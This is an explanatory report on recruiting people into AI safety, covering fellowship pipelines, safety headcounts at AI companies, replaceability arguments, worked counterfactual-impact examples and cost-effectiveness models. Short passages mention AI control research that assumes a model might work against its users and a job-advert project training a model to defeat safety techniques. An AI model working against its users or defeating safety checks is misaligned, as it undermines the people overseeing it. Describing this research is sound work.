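# Recruiting talented people into AI safety: what it costs, and whether placing them at AI companies has helped

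## Who is recruited into AI safety, and where they go

AI safety is work that aims to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms range from deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon, to systems that pursue aims their developers never intended and that people can no longer correct. Since the mid-2010s, charities, philanthropic funders and training programmes have drawn researchers and policy staff into this work, and many now have jobs at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Observers disagree about whether the recruits do more good in AI safety than they would have done in the work they gave up. They also disagree about whether safety-minded staff at the companies have made AI development less dangerous or helped to speed it up.

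Both disputes bear on which job a researcher finishing a doctorate in machine learning should take. She can join the safety team of a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. She can join an independent evaluator such as METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, does similar testing and hires similar people. Or she can work in another field, applying machine learning to drug discovery, for example. A policy analyst can join a company's policy team, a think tank, or a ministry or legislative office, or work on a different subject such as pandemic preparedness. For either of them, the opportunity cost of a job is the value of the best option they turn down to take it.

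### What the jobs involve

Alignment research tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, including in situations its developers did not foresee. According to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, Anthropic wants people who can supervise models that exceed human ability in some domain and keep them honest and useful. One sample project in its job advert is to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well existing defences hold up. OpenAI asks its alignment researchers to design experiments that test whether a model follows human intentions and values.

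Other technical staff work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to find out why it produces its outputs, or on evaluations, tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Researchers in AI control assume that a model might be working against its users, and look for safeguards that would still work if it were.

AI governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. Someone in this field might draft legislation, advise a regulator on chip exports, or write a company's internal rules on when a model is too dangerous to release.

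A safety role is a job whose main purpose is to reduce risk, such as one in alignment research, security or risk policy. A capabilities role is one whose main effect is to make models more powerful or the company more successful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ people in both, so the type of role depends on the job, not the employer. Some work is hard to classify. For example, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably may remove some risks, but it also gives the company a better product to sell.

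### How people get in

People often first encounter AI safety through 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to help others the most. It publishes career guides, advises people one to one, and runs a job board that lists openings at AI companies, at non-profits and in government. It recommends some of the roles at AI companies and warns against others.

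The usual next step for researchers is a fellowship, a few months of research under an experienced mentor. One of the best known is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120, or roughly one in eighteen, received offers, according to MATS (2026), an analysis of the programme's selection process and alumni. A language model screened out applicants clearly below the bar, and the programme then scored the rest with rubrics, again using a language model. About 600 reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

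Money is only part of the reason so few applicants get into AI safety. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the field has too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Organisations therefore hire very selectively, and promising candidates are turned away. MATS also found that AI automation is raising the standard for what a human researcher has to contribute. If MATS is right, an additional experienced recruit is worth much more to the field than an additional beginner, so whether AI safety "needs people" depends on how experienced they are.

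Separate programmes bring people into AI policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, places fellows with technical expertise in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025. Its researchers advise AI companies and governments on policy, so fellows meet people from both early on.

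AI companies have begun to run their own entry routes. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists an Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. Most of the programmes listed require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning, and several are specifically for people changing careers.

A few donors pay for much of this recruiting. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and it has funded 80,000 Hours, MATS, Horizon and GovAI. In 2021 Moskovitz also invested in the first large funding round of Anthropic, one of the companies that hire the recruits.

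### How safety staff came to work at AI companies

Open Philanthropy's dealings with the companies began in March 2017, when it granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. In its public write-up, Open Philanthropy said it made the grant chiefly to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

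Dario Amodei went on to lead research at OpenAI. Around the end of 2020 he left with his sister and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. According to Parmy Olson's column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026), they complained that OpenAI had become too commercial and presented Anthropic as more focused on safety. Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat in 2021 and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. People in the field still disagree about whether founding OpenAI and Anthropic brought dangerous AI closer.

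Safety teams inside the companies grew unevenly over the same years. OpenAI and DeepMind each had a small group by 2017. In 2023 OpenAI announced a much larger effort, the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The company promised 20 per cent of its computing power for the research. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both men had left, Leike for Anthropic.

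The current size of the teams is hard to determine because the companies do not publish figures. Olson asked for them, but the companies declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff who do safety-related work. Glass.ai found 373 such people among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3 per cent. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

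The number could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), and it will have missed staff whose public profiles are vague or absent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson, whose Bloomberg column Mint republished, that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic added that all its key teams do safety work, not just one department. This is a fair objection, since a search for safety staff would miss an engineer who spends half her week on safeguards, but Anthropic could settle it by publishing a count.

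### How many people work in the field

The most detailed public count of the whole field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. For the new figures, he found organisations through web searches and Google's Gemini research tool, then visited each one's website and estimated how many of its people worked on AI safety. A curve fitted to his yearly figures from 2010 to 2025 shows technical staff growing by 21 per cent a year.

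McAleese's technical list includes 90 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, about one in seven of those then active. He counted another 20 in governance work at OpenAI and DeepMind. These numbers are far below Glass.ai's 373, although the two cover the same companies except that Glass.ai includes xAI instead of Meta. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety research and estimated their size from research agendas and publications, while Glass.ai also counted people who secure the systems or protect users' mental health. The companies also hired during the few months between the two counts. Neither number can be treated as the definitive share of safety staff at a company unless the reader knows which jobs it covers.

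Commenters found both omissions and overcounting in the field count. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics. He added that the technical list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that do call themselves AI safety groups. He put his own centre's technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10. A commenter from Cambridge said the list counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, of whom perhaps a quarter worked on the risks in question. The technical table also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The Berkeley researcher expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems right because readers can't tell from the list that an organisation is missing.

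Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, estimated in a passing online comment that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. He gave no method, but he sees more of the field's hiring than most people, and a figure in that range is consistent with the known omissions in the lower count.

A more thorough census is under way. In spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor to find every organisation working on AI safety and to determine or estimate its headcount and yearly spending. His notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), don't give totals, which he expected MATS to publish in a formal report later in the year, but they explain why the counting is difficult. The same people held senior positions at several organisations, often because funders had taken advisory or leadership posts at the groups they supported. Contractors can be missed entirely, as he noted of himself. Some organisations also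 work on other subjects, and any rule for dividing up their staff is somewhat arbitrary. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, spends an estimated 10 to 25 per cent of its effort on AI risk and the rest on subjects such as biosecurity and global health. He also reported, with surprise, that xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have almost no safety staff.

Employers' demand for AI safety staff has also grown, by 91 per cent in a year, LinkedIn said in October 2026, according to Segye Ilbo. LinkedIn's category includes people who build safeguards into ordinary commercial products, so the figure cannot be compared with the other counts.

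### Where programme alumni end up

Most of the data on alumni comes from the programmes themselves. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, published by MATS in 2024, used responses from 72 people, 46 per cent of the alumni of its first four programmes. Nearly four in five described their work as alignment research or something close to it. A second survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. The summary in MATS's analysis of this survey says that 50 to 80 per cent or more of respondents across cohorts reported working at an AI safety non-profit or company. The analysis also has a column for work at a "frontier lab", with values between 50 and 100 per cent, but these are inconsistent with the summary and are not a reliable measure of the share of alumni working at frontier AI companies.

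Both surveys relied on volunteers. Alumni who have left the field, or who now help train larger models, have less reason to respond than those doing what the programme hoped for. MATS accepts this and treats its 2025 results as an upper bound on its impact. When asked in the 2025 survey what the programme had done for them, respondents mentioned better research skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times and professional connections 24 times. A good part of the programme's value therefore lies in helping people get hired, which counts for less if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

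Counts based on public profiles don't depend on who answers a survey. A hand count in 2025 covered 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI's. It found that around 30, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier AI companies outside the explicit safety teams, and that about 80 per cent had stayed in AI safety. The person who made the count worked fast, took some of the data from AI tools, and had no formal definition of AI safety work, so the figures give only a rough order of magnitude. The count also doesn't show how many alumni work on the companies' safety teams, the number that would matter most to the dispute about companies.

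Only the 2024 survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, describes individual cases. Three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, though two of them answered too late to be counted in the published percentages. One was helping what they called "AI safety-boosting" start-ups. The other two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its general abilities from very large amounts of text. One of these two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining", and MATS listed it under capabilities because the respondent had ticked that box.

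## How to measure what a recruit would otherwise have done

The counterfactual impact of someone who takes a safety role is the total value of what everyone does if she takes the job, minus the total value of what everyone does if she turns it down. Her work in the role is not all added value, because the employer would usually have hired someone else. The totals include everyone because one hire can move several people. For example, the runner-up looks for work elsewhere, and an employer whose offer the recruit declined hires another applicant.

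### The replaceability argument

The best-known treatment of the problem is *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. MacAskill imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor in a poor country. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if she declines, the charity will hire someone nearly as good, who saves nine. If Sophie takes the job, one more life is saved each week than if she declines.

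MacAskill used the point to argue for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Whoever would otherwise hold that job would probably give little away, so almost all of Sophie's donations would be extra. He guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also guessed that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. Together these guesses make donating 40 times as valuable as working at the charity she would have joined (2 × 10 × 2), with the last factor of two coming from replaceability.

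He then applied the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie turns down a job as a petrochemical engineer, the company will hire someone else, whose work will release at least as much carbon dioxide. So taking the job adds no emissions and might even reduce them. People now make the same argument about jobs at frontier AI companies.

MacAskill conceded in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than this, but set the complications aside because they did not affect his philosophical point, though they do affect anyone choosing between two jobs. Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had already raised one of them in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). He criticised the habit of comparing a person with a single replacement, because the replacement also leaves a gap that someone else fills, and so on down a chain. He proposed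 counting the effect at each step.

80,000 Hours withdrew the simple version, and apologised for it, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It admitted that it had sometimes implied that a person's direct impact is close to zero, and had used the idea as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It worried that it had put people off working at valuable organisations, including its own. It changed its view because the employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next one, and the person who misses out can do good work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours also pointed out that even if only half of a person's apparent impact is really hers, half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

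### A worked example

An invented case shows how these corrections change the answer. Ruth has offers for a safety post at an AI company and a job at a government institute. She would do 10 units of good at the company and 7 at the institute. Karl is the company's second choice and would do 8 units there, or 5 elsewhere. Dana is the institute's second choice and would do 4 units there, or 2 elsewhere.

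| | Ruth joins the company | Ruth joins the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Company post | Ruth: 10 | Karl: 8 |
| Institute post | Dana: 4 | Ruth: 7 |
| Work elsewhere | Karl: 5 | Dana: 2 |
| Total | 19 | 17 |

Ruth would do 2 units more good than Karl at the company and 3 more than Dana at the institute. MacAskill's single comparison would favour the institute, which is the wrong choice because the comparison leaves out what the runner-up does next. Karl would still do 5 units of good elsewhere if he missed out, while Dana would do only 2. Counting that work, Ruth adds 7 units by taking the company post and 5 by taking the institute post, compared with taking neither. Choosing the company over the institute therefore adds 2 units, although she would see herself producing 10.

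Now suppose the company post also does 6 units of harm whoever holds it, perhaps because the work helps the company build stronger models sooner. If the company would hire Karl in Ruth's place, the harm happens whether or not she joins. The total falls to 13 if she joins and 11 if she doesn't, so she still adds 2 units by joining.

The company might instead leave the post empty if Ruth declines, because it doesn't think Karl is good enough. Ruth would then do 7 units at the institute, Karl and Dana would do 5 and 2 elsewhere, and nobody would do the harm. The total would be 14, against 13 if she joins the company, so joining causes a loss of 1 unit.

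So with a harmful post, whether Ruth should join depends on whether the company is short of people. If *p* is her estimate of the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, her expected gain from joining is 2 − 3*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below two thirds. With a harmless post, a shortage strengthens the case for joining. She would then do 19 units of good at the company and 14 at the institute, a gain of 5, because the company's safety work would not get done without her.

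### Whether the company would fill the post anyway

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), 80,000 Hours tells readers not to rely on replaceability to excuse a harmful job at an AI company. One reason it gives is that doing harm is wrong even if someone else would do it instead. Its other reasons are claims about how hiring works, and they vary in strength.

The guide argues that a job offer is evidence that the candidate will do the work better than the next person would, which is bad if the work is harmful. This is right for capabilities roles, where a better researcher produces a stronger model, but the argument is weaker for safety roles. Suppose the harm in the example rises with output, so that Ruth does 6 units of harm and Karl does 4.8. The net gain from Ruth joining falls from 2 to 0.8 but is still positive. A skilled safety researcher might also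 do less harm than her replacement, for instance by keeping a dangerous result unpublished.

The 80,000 Hours guide cites pay and hiring speed as evidence that AI companies are short of talent. But high pay does not show that a post would stay empty. A company can offer a very large salary to get the best of a hundred able applicants and still hire the second best if that person declines. Posts that stay open for months, or that a company withdraws when its first choice declines, would be better evidence, but the guide gives no figures on these. The shortage may also depend on seniority. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen to its fellowship, yet the hiring managers it interviewed could not find enough senior researchers. Fellowships are not company jobs, but the contrast suggests that a company can fill a junior safety post more easily than a team lead post.

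The guide also says that a larger supply of talent means more work gets done. Textbook labour economics agrees, and gives a way to work out how much more. When one more qualified person enters a market, pay falls slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave. The net addition is

demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

where each elasticity is the percentage change in jobs or workers when pay changes by 1 per cent. If a company has a fixed number of posts and will fill them at any price, demand elasticity is zero and the newcomer adds nobody. If the two elasticities are equal, she adds half a worker. Nobody seems to have measured either elasticity for AI safety researchers, so the formula rules out only the extreme claims, that everyone is replaceable or that no one is.

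Finally, 80,000 Hours says replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight. It is hard to model, but ignoring it means assuming that whichever post Ruth refuses will stay empty. Only then should she compare 4 units at the company (10 minus 6 of harm) with 7 at the institute. A junior job with hundreds of applicants is unlikely to stay empty, so a rough guess about what the employer would do is better. In 2015, 80,000 Hours suggested that candidates ask the employer, and a hiring manager can often say whether there is a second choice.

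### How far ahead of the runner-up the best candidate is

Ruth's calculation also needs a figure for how good Karl is. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explains that even when hundreds of people apply, whether the second best is almost as good as the best depends on how ability varies among applicants.

More applicants can narrow or widen the expected gap in ability between the best applicant and the runner-up, depending on how ability is distributed. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the expected gap is about 9 points with ten applicants and 0.1 points with a thousand, so the runner-up in a large round is practically as good as the winner. Under an exponential distribution, where higher ability is progressively rarer, the expected gap stays the same however many people apply. Under some distributions with a few extreme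 outliers, it grows. For example, under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, a hundred times as many applicants makes the expected gap about ten times as wide.

Research output may well be closer to the last of these. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours noted that some people who study productivity put the variation between researchers at a hundredfold. However, that variation is in what researchers produce over a career, which an employer has to predict from a CV, a work test and some interviews. If the employer can't reliably pick out the best applicant, the person it hires will on average be less far ahead of the runner-up than the distribution implies.

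### What employers would give up to keep a hire

80,000 Hours tried to estimate the value of a hire by surveying leaders of organisations in the effective altruism movement, most of them small non-profits. It published the 2017 results in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* and the 2018 results in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*. It asked the 2018 respondents how much money would make up for a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years. The 2017 question was similar.

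| Type of hire | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1.0 million | $3.0 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

A separate 2018 question, closer to AI safety, asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. Respondents were asked to imagine someone who joins the community immediately, but weren't told what she did before. A respondent who took the question literally would give no value to the work she gave up, although for a real recruit that work is the opportunity cost.

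The sums are far above typical salaries, and 80,000 Hours warned readers from the start not to put much weight on them. Respondents answered quickly, and some may have had the previous year's results in mind. They also had a reason to give high figures, which make their staff look valuable. Three of the 37 people in the 2018 survey worked for 80,000 Hours, which recruits for the organisations surveyed.

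In its 2019 notes, 80,000 Hours thought that mistakes had probably inflated the numbers. It also suggested that organisations that can easily raise money may have little use for an extra million dollars, in which case a high answer shows that they place a low value on donations rather than a high value on staff. And an employer would pay to keep a recent hire partly to avoid repeating selection and training, but a new applicant can't count that saving as part of her own impact.

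The remaining explanation is that some hires really are worth far more than others. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year. Each takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time, so their net contributions are $50,000, $10,000 and zero. The best candidate produces only 36 per cent more than the second, but the net contribution is five times as large. This matters for AI safety, where senior researchers have little time to supervise. It also explains how an employer can turn away a capable runner-up and leave a post empty.

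80,000 Hours drafted a better question for a future survey. It asks respondents to imagine choosing between an applicant who is as far ahead of the next best as their last hire seemed to be, and a sum of money to give to any organisations they like. The first option accounts for the runner-up they could otherwise have hired, and the second avoids the problem that some organisations have no use for more money.

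A later survey took up part of this idea. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities, working with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, questioned 25 people at a meeting of leaders in the movement. It asked them how much more they valued their first-choice candidate than their second and, separately, how much more they valued filling a post than leaving it empty.

| Average answer, 2024 | Junior post | Senior post |
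|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

These figures are the most useful of their kind because they separate the two quantities Ruth needs. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that the best candidate's lead over the runner-up is worth about a third of the value of filling the post, and so that the employer would have got about two thirds of the benefit without her. That is more than the half MacAskill guessed for charity work, and much less than the nine lives in ten in his example.

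Answers varied widely, and a few large ones pull up the averages. The median difference in value between first and second choice was $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and some said they found these questions especially hard to understand. They worked for effective altruism organisations, not AI companies, which can pay far more and may find second choices easier to hire. The survey also gives some support to the idea that posts go unfilled, because for many employers the runner-up for a junior post may be barely worth hiring. The median value of a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be about what it costs to hire someone.

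### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, tried to compare programmes that bring people into the field, including some of its own, by the research their recruits go on to do. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes models built for CAIS that measure this research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

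For each participant in a programme, the modellers calculate:

QARYs = *S* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *s*(*t*) d*t*

*S* converts the participant's likely job into an equivalent number of research scientists, counting a professor as 10 and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. *A* is ability, with 1 as the average. The integral runs over the 60 years after the programme starts. At each point it multiplies the hours spent on research (*h*), the relevance of the topic (*r*), productivity relative to the person's peak (*p*), a discount for later research (*d*) and the chance that the person still works in AI (*s*). The modellers calculate this with and without the programme, take the difference, and divide the total by the cost in millions of dollars.

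Their simplest example is a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work from year 2 to year 60. The programme moves all ten from irrelevant research into work on adversarial robustness. Each student is therefore worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the group 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. This example leaves out the discount, changes in productivity and the chance of leaving AI. The real estimates include all three, which changes the results drastically.

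| Programme | Cost | QARYs per $1 million before these adjustments | After them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high-school students) | $9 million | 340 | 4.7 |
| CAIS summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |

For comparison, the model estimates that paying an exceptionally able scientist to spend a year on a relevant topic produces 170 QARYs per million dollars. The two cheapest ways of reaching a student do about as well or better. CAIS's own course scores poorly, so the modellers did not obviously favour their client. The main organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss its inputs with the modellers, who say they leaned towards optimism to compensate.

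Much of the fall between the two columns comes from discounting later research. The modellers treat research as 20 per cent less valuable for each year it is delayed, so a year of work done eight years from now counts for about a sixth of a year done today. They reason that a research topic often grows exponentially at first, which gives early contributors outsized influence. Other people think the most useful safety work will need more advanced models than exist today, and would set the discount at zero or below. The choice of discount rate greatly affects the totals but usually not the ranking. The exception is the student group, which comes first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones because it includes doctoral students who start research soon.

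The estimates are most sensitive to assumptions about relevance. The modellers acknowledge that switching between two plausible views of which topics matter can change a programme's final impact a thousandfold. By comparison, the discount, productivity and the chance of leaving AI together reduce the estimates by a factor of 20 to 70. No experiment has established whether an interpretability project is worth ten or a thousand times as much as one on adversarial robustness. The relevance weights come from CAIS staff and the practitioners they surveyed, and the modellers describe many of the other inputs as first-pass guesses.

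The formula also leaves out most of what made Ruth's case complicated. If a programme helps a student win a research job, another applicant loses it, and the formula does not count what that applicant does next. It also does not subtract anything for harm. Because the scale credits only technical AI safety research, designing vaccines counts as zero when it is what a student would otherwise have done, the same as doing nothing useful. QARYs can help a funder choose between two programmes that recruit similar students, since the same omissions affect both, but they cannot show whether the vaccine designer should have switched.

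## Whether drawing more people into AI safety is worth what other fields lose

A vaccine designer who moves into AI safety stops using her skills on vaccines. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much an extra person adds to AI safety and how well the vaccine project would do without her. Recruiters have argued the first point at length, but there is almost no evidence on the second.

### The case for recruiting more people

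80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while also researching careers in areas such as pandemic prevention, nuclear security and animal welfare. In spring 2025 it decided to put its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It gave its reasons in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that few people were working on the risks, and that people who started early could still shape the laws and norms for such systems, because governments had not yet settled them.

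The last claim is easy to support. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in November 2026, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL. Kidd's highest estimate for the whole AI safety field is 4,000 people.

An extra person tends to add more to a small field than to a large one because people tend to take on the most promising projects first. A common simplification is that every doubling of a field's workforce brings roughly the same benefit. The next recruit then adds roughly *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of people already in the field and *k* depends on how serious and how solvable the problem is. If two problems have the same *k*, a field of 2,000 gains ten times as much from one more person as a field of 20,000. But *k* may well differ, and a field can be small because nobody knows what would help, which would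 lower its *k*.

The argument from high stakes has the same weakness. Suppose 10,000 extra people, over their careers, cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one percentage point. That saves 80 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 per recruit, far more than almost any other career could save. If they cut the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, each recruit saves eight lives in expectation. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth, so the case for recruiting depends on how much the recruits would reduce the risk, as well as on how bad the catastrophe would be.

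A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in the next few years lowers the expected value of saving a child from malaria by about 10 per cent. So although work in other fields will be worthless if AI kills everyone, as people sometimes point out, this is a weaker reason to move people into AI safety than it seems.

Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours changed its estimate of when AGI could arrive from "by 2030" to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It doesn't give either period more than a 50% chance. Later arrival weakens the argument for dropping other subjects immediately, though it also gives new recruits more time to become useful.

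80,000 Hours kept its strategy when the forecast changed. It had posted its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a user called untanglerfish suggested that it commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if short timelines proved wrong. The trigger might be AI investment below a stated sum, or models failing a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but its announcement gave no threshold. A public threshold would let outsiders judge whether a new forecast should change the advice.

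### What other fields lose

80,000 Hours acknowledged to forum readers that it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and that those areas "will be more neglected" as a result. It kept its old articles online and continued to list jobs outside AI, but set a higher bar for including them. It also suggested that someone else start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and directed readers to existing organisations such as Animal Advocacy Careers. It still didn't think that everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

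One commenter, whom the staff addressed as Rocky, replied that newer and smaller projects could not soon replace an adviser with thirteen years of experience and a trusted name. Rocky would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. Rocky also argued that short timelines make some other fields more urgent, because if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they share 80,000 Hours' view of AI.

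An 80,000 Hours staff member largely agreed about the importance of that work. The organisation had recently updated its advice on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. It also said it would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, so some biosecurity work would still qualify. A biologist who leaves a pandemic-preparedness institute to test whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen is still working on biosecurity, but her institute has to find someone else to plan for natural outbreaks.

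Nobody seems to have published data on how many people have left biosecurity, global health, animal welfare, academia or other public policy for AI safety, or on who filled the posts they left. Alumni surveys show where recruits ended up, but a comparison also requires data on what other fields lost. Much of that loss would be hard to observe anyway. For example, a student who reads about AI at 20 and never applies for a job in global health isn't recorded as leaving the field.

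Kidd's career shows that academia loses people to AI safety, but not that it loses much research. He was a quantum physicist in Australia before he became co-executive director of MATS. He tells the story in *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, on BlueDot Stories, a podcast about people who work on AI risks. He almost didn't finish his doctorate, so he might have left physics anyway. If he had stayed, any university post he won might otherwise have gone to another physicist.

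The damage probably varies a great deal between fields. A charity that has many good applicants and little money can replace a programme officer. A small animal-welfare group may have only one person who knows how to negotiate with supermarkets. A professor who leaves a university stops training doctoral students, including some who would have gone into AI safety themselves. A ministry that loses an experienced official may wait years for a junior colleague to gain the same contacts and authority. These are reasons to expect the loss to depend on seniority, but no one has tested them using data on people who changed fields.

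### Too many applicants and too few research leads

Plenty of people want to enter AI safety. MATS turned away more than 2,000 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. If each spent two working days applying, together they gave up about 18 years of work. Some will have learned from applying, but recruiters should count that time as a loss from attracting more applicants than the field can use.

Supervision is much scarcer. The same MATS cohort had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*. The mentors came from organisations such as Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control. If each mentor had taken one more fellow, the programme could have nearly doubled without more applicants.

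MATS interviewed hiring managers and looked for ways to make newcomers easier to employ. It recommended that mentors evaluate trainees in a standard way, which would presumably help employers compare candidates. It also recommended giving trainees access to the kind of code that organisations use in production, and placing future policy staff in policy organisations. This experience could reduce the supervision recruits need in their first jobs, which may help more than further advertising.

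Demand also differs between types of researcher. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, an earlier MATS study based on 31 interviews, described three types. "Connectors" define new lines of research, "iterators" develop them through experiments, and "amplifiers" help teams grow. Frontier AI companies wanted experienced iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Small non-profits also wanted iterators, preferably with some experience.

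Kidd said in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that this pattern has started to change. Organisations have grown, and AI coding agents now do some of the engineering that used to keep people out. If agents can write and run more experiments, teams will need more people who can choose the right experiments and manage staff, skills that few people acquire in a three-month fellowship.

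A hypothetical example shows why seniority matters so much. A research lead does 4 units of good through her own research and can supervise four juniors. Each junior does 3 units under supervision, or 2 in another job. Every existing lead has a full team.

| Recruit | Total if she joins AI safety | Total if she doesn't | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior who is slightly better than the last one hired | 5.3 | 5 | 0.3 |
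| Software engineer who can become a research lead | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Biosecurity research lead | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The junior does 3.3 units in AI safety but takes a place from someone who would have done 3, and either of them would do 2 units elsewhere. The engineer would do 2 units in her current job. In AI safety she does 4 herself and opens places for four juniors, who together do 12 units instead of the 8 they would otherwise have done.

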